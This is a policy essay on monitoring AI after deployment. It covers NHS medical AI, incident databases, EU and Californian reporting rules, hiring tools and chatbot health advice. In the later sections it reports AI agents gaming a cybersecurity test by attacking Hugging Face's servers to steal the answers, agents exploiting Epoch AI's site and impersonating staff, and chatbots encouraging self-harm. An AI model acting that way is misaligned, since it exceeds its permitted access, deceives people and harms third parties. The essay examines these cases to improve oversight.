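The disadvantage of a national monitor is that its analysts know less about what is happening in each hospital. They may see a rise in recalls without knowing that a new scanner caused it, so they would have to ask the hospital, as England's health care regulator did for about half of its alerts on hospital deaths. A national AI monitor would therefore need hospital staff with enough time to answer such questions. It would also need patients' trust, which earlier English data projects lost.

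The MHRA is an obvious candidate to run the service, but it would then both collect suppliers' data and decide whether to fine them, so suppliers might share fewer of their logs. NHS England already holds much of the patient data, but it promotes the use of AI in the hospitals it would be checking. Whoever ran the service would need funding that outlasts a pilot. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the UK government's response to earlier expert advice, ministers accepted only "in principle" that the MHRA should have a long-term funding commitment for this kind of regulation.

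### Dividing the work

The Commission proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals, health professionals, regulators and others. Contracts would specify which risks the supplier and the hospital must each control, so front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This is sensible because no single party has all the information. But if a contract specifies only that both sides will monitor the tool, each could assume the other is doing it.

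It would be safer to give each task to one party. For the scanner upgrade that De Vries and colleagues described, a contract could have required the hospital to warn the supplier beforehand, and required the supplier to test the tool on images from the new software. The hospital would then check the recall rate every day for the first few weeks and stop using the tool if the rate passed an agreed limit. A national service would warn other hospitals with the same scanner and later check the cancer registry for missed tumours.

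Dividing the work does not decide who pays compensation if a patient suffers harm. Of the patients and members of the public who answered the call for evidence, 75% thought current liability law was unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents thought it had gaps but worked in most cases. The Commission's researchers found no consistent view on how to divide liability between manufacturers, hospitals and professionals. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's commentary from before the final recommendations, notes that a taskforce of senior lawyers was preparing a statement on the subject. The taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient cannot sue the software.

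Liability could discourage monitoring. A hospital that monitored its AI and ignored an alarm might be easier to sue than one that had never monitored it. Making monitoring compulsory would reduce the legal advantage of not doing it.

### Industry's objections and a narrower alternative

Many companies think the existing rules already cost too much. In the call for evidence, 65% of industry respondents called the current framework restrictive, while 77% of patients and members of the public called it loose. Both groups may be right, because rules can be slow and repetitive before a sale and weak afterwards. The survey's single scale from "too restrictive" to "too loose" did not separate the two stages.

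techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reports that NHS organisations often repeat one another's checks. Its members blame worries about liability and the lack of any way for a hospital to rely on a central decision. They suggest a single assessment, or "innovator passport", that would open the whole NHS to a product once it had met the main requirements. They also want quicker routes for low-risk tools and small updates.

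This complaint deserves more attention from people who favour strict monitoring, because staff who repeat paperwork have less time to watch tools in use. If one hospital has reviewed a product's encryption, 100 others could accept that review and lose little. Accepting its review of the product's threshold would be riskier, because the same mammography program can recall too many women at one service and too few at another. A passport would work best if it removed the repeated documents but kept a short local test.

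The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed targeted revalidation without sharing patient data. Revalidation means testing a tool again after approval. A hospital could do this on its own computers with its own scans, for example after an update or a change of scanner, and report only the results. This would address much of the privacy objection and cost less than constantly monitoring every tool.

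Its main weakness is the small number of known cases at any one hospital. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% after a change of scanner. To detect this reliably, analysts need about 1,100 cancers from before the change and 1,100 from after it. A screening service the size of Nottingham's finds roughly 220 a year, so it would need five years to collect enough from the new scanner. If 20 such services made the same change, each could test the tool on about 55 cancers from the new scanner, collected over three months, and send a central team the number tested and the number the tool flagged.

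Targeted tests also depend on someone noticing a change. A hospital can retest the day after a scanner upgrade, but no one would order a test for a gradual change in patients that nobody had noticed. And unless the hospital learns about cancers diagnosed later or elsewhere, its test set will contain mostly cancers that its own readers found. A tool could do well on those while missing the same tumours the readers missed. Revalidation is a good way to check known changes cheaply, but it can't replace links to a cancer registry.

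### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about responsibility, and more data would not resolve them. They include whether a company should be allowed to see the records of patients its product may have harmed, whether taxpayers or suppliers should pay for monitoring, and whether a radiologist who follows wrong advice should share the blame.

Other disagreements are factual. Companies that call surveillance burdensome and patients who call it inadequate disagree partly about how many hours it takes, how often tools get worse and how soon each method would detect the decline. Few good figures exist on any of this for tools in live use. AI Airlock Phase 3 could supply some if it recorded the staff time spent on each tool, the number of alerts and how many turned out to be real faults. The organisers could also insert known faults into test copies of the software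 without telling the people watching the charts, then measure how long the supplier, the hospital and a central team each took to find the faults.

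## What this offers general AI incident monitoring

Most of what the public knows about AI failures outside medicine comes from journalists. Two large databases collect their stories. The researcher Sean McGregor began building one of them, the AI Incident Database, in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828. Recent entries include a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and an altered video in which a Slovenian surgeon seems to endorse a parasite remedy.

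The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that draws on news articles. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm), but many are duplicates. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

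News coverage is also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. California offers a rare chance to check this, because companies that test driverless cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on driverless cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. Some of the gap arises because the database also covers other states and news stories leave out minor collisions. Still, someone using only the database could hardly have told which months had the most collisions.

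The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news and describes that share as falling. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the same data, reported a rising number of incidents but a stable share. Neither a falling nor a stable share shows whether AI is becoming safer, because incidents are measured against the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. If a boom in AI investment doubled AI news, the share would halve without any change in harm.

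The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws, to make reports easier to compare. The framework could do for AI some of what the MedDRA dictionary does for drug reactions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report. Existing databases are far from consistent. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers every entry. They also ask whether the same failure in many places should count as one incident or many. The choice can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in that database for 2025, and a language model estimated that these described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

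### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppliers have 2 days to report disruption of infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents. These deadlines are similar to those for medical devices in Britain.

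Companies will probably have little to report under this rule for another year. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its requirements for high-risk AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The reporting duty is in a different part of the Act and has no new date, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed too. The European Commission consulted on guidance for these reports in September 2025 but had not published a final version by late July 2026.

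Medical AI will come under both the AI Act and device law. To limit double reporting, Article 73 of the Act requires reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves deaths and injuries to device law. If an AI that reads scans missed more cancers in one ethnic group, its supplier might have to report the missed cancers under device law and the possible discrimination under the AI Act, which could leave two authorities with only part of the evidence each.

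The EU's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, already apply. Developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, although those whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A late draft of the voluntary code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), committed signatories to report the chain of events, the likely root cause and the outputs that contributed. Those details would help an investigator more than the first report on a British medical device, which need not give the software version. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different bodies, none of which has to combine or publish them.

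California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of a developer by its model that materially raises such a risk. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a report must give the date and explain why the incident qualifies.

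In July 2026 this definition excluded a large cyberattack by AI. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity test to a group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Mission Local, about 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. A state official said at a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators released them. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

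Even when a company does report, the public won't see the details, because people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary, which may leave out trade secrets, is due on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs to ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York copied California's definition, so its law would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack too.

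### A hiring tool and the five requirements

None of these systems is designed to show how often an AI tool harms people. Health surveillance needs an exposure record, the tool's version, the outcome, a denominator and a comparison group. Many of these are missing in other fields, such as hiring. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists an experimental tool that Amazon reportedly built between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants. Amazon reportedly trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and its rankings allegedly showed gender bias. The entry has 34 reports about this one tool.

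Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a similar product, now used by 500 employers, treats women unfairly. What follows is inferred from the health evidence and is not tested in the works cited here. Each employer's recruitment system probably records which applicants the tool scored, and the supplier should know which version was running. But no one collects these records in one place, and applicants may not know that software assessed them. The supplier could provide a denominator by counting the people the tool has scored, but it has little reason to publish the number.

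Outcomes are the hardest part to monitor outside health care. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a cancer registry records it. But when hiring software rejects a good applicant, the applicant goes to work somewhere else and the employer never finds out that the rejection was a mistake.

The investigator also needs a comparison group. If the tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, it may be biased, or the men may have had more relevant experience. If human recruiters used to shortlist 20% of men and 12% of similar women, the tool has narrowed the gap. The table compares hiring software with two products that are easier to monitor.

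| Requirement | Hip implants in England | Driverless cars tested in California | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Registry entry for each operation | Company's trip records | Scattered among employers |
| Version | Make and model in the registry | Company's records | Supplier's records |
| Outcome | Repeat operation | Collision, reported by law | Known for people hired, not for those rejected |
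| Denominator | Operations in the registry | Miles driven, reported yearly | Not published |
| Comparison group | Other implants | Human drivers | Applicants assessed without the tool, if employers kept the data |

A tool that assesses claims for state benefits should be easier to monitor than hiring software. A single agency often makes the decisions, identifies each claimant by a national number and records the result of any appeal. Successful appeals would reveal some wrong refusals, though people who never appeal would be as hard to follow as patients whose scans the AI cleared. In the Nordic countries, where personal numbers also cover tax, analysts could check whether people refused benefits later had very low incomes, or whether applicants rejected by hiring software went on to earn as much as those who got the job.

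The EU's rules will cover public bodies more fully than private employers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk AI intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool on sale to private employers before December 2027 must comply only if its supplier substantially modifies it later. That gives suppliers a reason to describe their updates as minor, which would make version records even more valuable.

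### Methods that could carry over

Several works argue that the health model can be useful outside medicine. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* is mainly about hospitals, but its proposals are meant to improve responses to AI incidents "in healthcare but also beyond". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, points to government reporting systems for medical complications, faulty equipment and aviation hazards. Abraham et al. and Mengesha et al. borrow methods from epidemiology because disease counts, like AI incident counts, depend on who gets tested and who reports.

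The clearest evidence is for publishing denominators, which measure how much a system is used. California requires companies to report the miles their driverless cars cover as well as the collisions, so incident rates can be calculated. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance (P = .27), so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer.

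Version identifiers should take little work to add, because suppliers already need them to manage their own software. They would be useful in any sector where suppliers update often. If complaints about a benefits tool doubled in March, an investigator would want to know whether the agency had installed a new version in February.

Drug safety investigators use reports to identify possible problems and records to test them, and this two-stage approach could also work for AI incidents outside health care. Automatic logs can't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. To test a suspected problem, investigators need complete records, such as California's collision reports.

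Abraham and colleagues suggest that where such records don't exist, a panel of experts could interpret news reports. To illustrate this, they used the AI Incident Database to identify three turning points for driverless cars in California, including Cruise's exit from the market after an incident in October 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, which makes turning points much easier to find. The same problem applies to the charts that could have caught Harold Shipman.

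Protected reporting may matter more outside medicine than inside it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that companies avoid writing down the harm their AI does because lawyers could use the documents against them in court. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might make one company's products safer, but other companies could keep making the same mistake, and people harmed by the AI would find it harder to prove their case.

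Aviation has a better solution. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines. This lets people admit a mistake without reporting it directly to their regulator. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI near misses. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

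Investigators should also be independent of the regulator. A regulator that approved a product, or decided that it needed no approval, may be slow to conclude that its decision was wrong. The HSSIB investigates safety in health care in England but doesn't license products, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States but doesn't regulate airlines. An equivalent body for AI would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when the public depended on what OpenAI and the outside investigators chose to release. The case for such a body is also an inference from other industries, and giving it access to companies' logs would require a law.

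McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments already share information about software weaknesses and companies object less to this than to a public list of harms. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms for AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would leave out harms that occur without an attack, such as those from a biased hiring tool.

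### Where the health comparison fails

Few other sectors have anything like a lifelong NHS number or a cancer registry. No national register records unfair rejections by employers or bad financial advice, for example. The NHS can also make data a condition of payment, whereas no single buyer could demand it from the suppliers of hiring software. But the NHS has not yet used this power to record AI use in its national imaging data, so a dominant purchaser does not guarantee that the data will be collected.

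AI agents make the gap wider. A hospital's AI reads a scan in one place, but an agent might send an email, book a flight and move money, leaving records with three different companies. Each company may see only a customer's account and not know that software was using it. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Trajectory said the agents used publicly available models, but Epoch did not name the models in its report because it had not verified which they were. A small shop, with less knowledge of AI than Epoch, is unlikely to be able to identify the model behind an agent. Agents could be set up to give their identity and version to each service they use, but a criminal would presumably make theirs give false details.

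Deliberate harm is a problem for the whole comparison with health, because fraudsters hide their use of AI, whereas drug companies don't hide which patients took their medicine. Nobody records most of the fraudsters' failed attempts either. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and to scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), they could not tell whether either was becoming more harmful per use of AI. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate the use of deepfake tools from the number of programmers who had bookmarked them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Bookmarks are a very weak measure of use, since one person can make thousands of fakes without bookmarking anything.

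Regulators may also have nobody to contact who can withdraw a harmful system. Uber suspended its driverless car tests at once after one of the cars killed a woman in 2018, but no one can recall a deepfake program that thousands of anonymous users have already copied. A registry could still measure the harm, but someone other than the developer would have to respond, such as a platform where deepfakes are shared. Abraham and colleagues' estimate of deepfake risk, which adjusts the number of incidents for media attention and the availability of tools, fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, although other events at the time could have contributed.

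### Medical advice at home

When people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, the health system may record what happens to them but not that they consulted the chatbot. Using chatbots for health questions is now common. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. About 72% of these users had used ChatGPT, and only 15% a product from a health care provider.

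Mengesha and colleagues used public figures to estimate how many American chatbot conversations involved people seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%, which a count of incidents alone would not have shown.

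The estimate is much less certain than those figures suggest. The researchers took the fall in the rate from OpenAI's tests of its own models and applied it to every company's chatbots. OpenAI ran those tests on difficult conversations, so the share of bad answers in ordinary ones was probably lower. The study also counted bad answers rather than injuries, because the researchers could not follow the users.

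Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do. It suggests indigestion, and he arrives at hospital six hours late with a heart attack. The hospital records the heart attack and perhaps the delay. The chatbot's developer has the conversation and the model version, but doesn't know about the heart attack. If he dies, EU law may require the developer to report the death, but only if the developer hears of it. One death from bad advice would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California law.

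Hospital records alone would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose 10,000 people a month have heart attacks, 20% of them reach hospital late, and 200 of the 10,000 ask a chatbot first. A bad update raises the share of those 200 who arrive late from 20% to 40%. The national total of late arrivals rises from 2,000 to 2,040, but chance alone would typically move it by about 40. If analysts knew which 200 people had asked a chatbot, they would see 80 late arrivals in that group instead of the expected 40, and chance would typically move that number by only about six.

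Several ways to close this gap are possible, though these are again inferences from the evidence on hospital AI. The simplest is for hospital staff to ask patients whether they consulted a chatbot and record the answer as a code. This would reveal little private information. But patients who came to harm might be more likely to mention a chatbot than those who didn't, few would know which version they had used, and those who died couldn't answer.

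Developers could publish how many health conversations each version of their model has in each country, grouped by topic. OpenAI has released a similar figure: about 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These totals would provide a denominator for incident rates and would protect privacy well if they were large enough, but they would not show which patients had the conversations.

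Linking conversations to medical records would show that, but it would intrude much more on privacy. Chatbot accounts don't normally contain an NHS number, so users would have to give one to a technology company or let the company send identifying details to someone who could match them to a record. The conversations may also cover work, money and relationships. Removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people were identified from supposedly anonymous data. Only a minority of people in the British survey supported NHS partnerships with technology companies at all. A study of volunteers who agreed to share both their conversations and their medical records would be easier to justify, though volunteers may use chatbots more carefully than other people.

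A safety body could test the chatbots without using anyone's records. It could write 500 descriptions of symptoms that call for an ambulance and give them to every new version. If wrong answers rose from 10 to 30 after an update, the rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The body would need to write some of the descriptions the way frightened people type, with the most important symptom last. It would also need to keep them all secret so that developers could not train their models on them.
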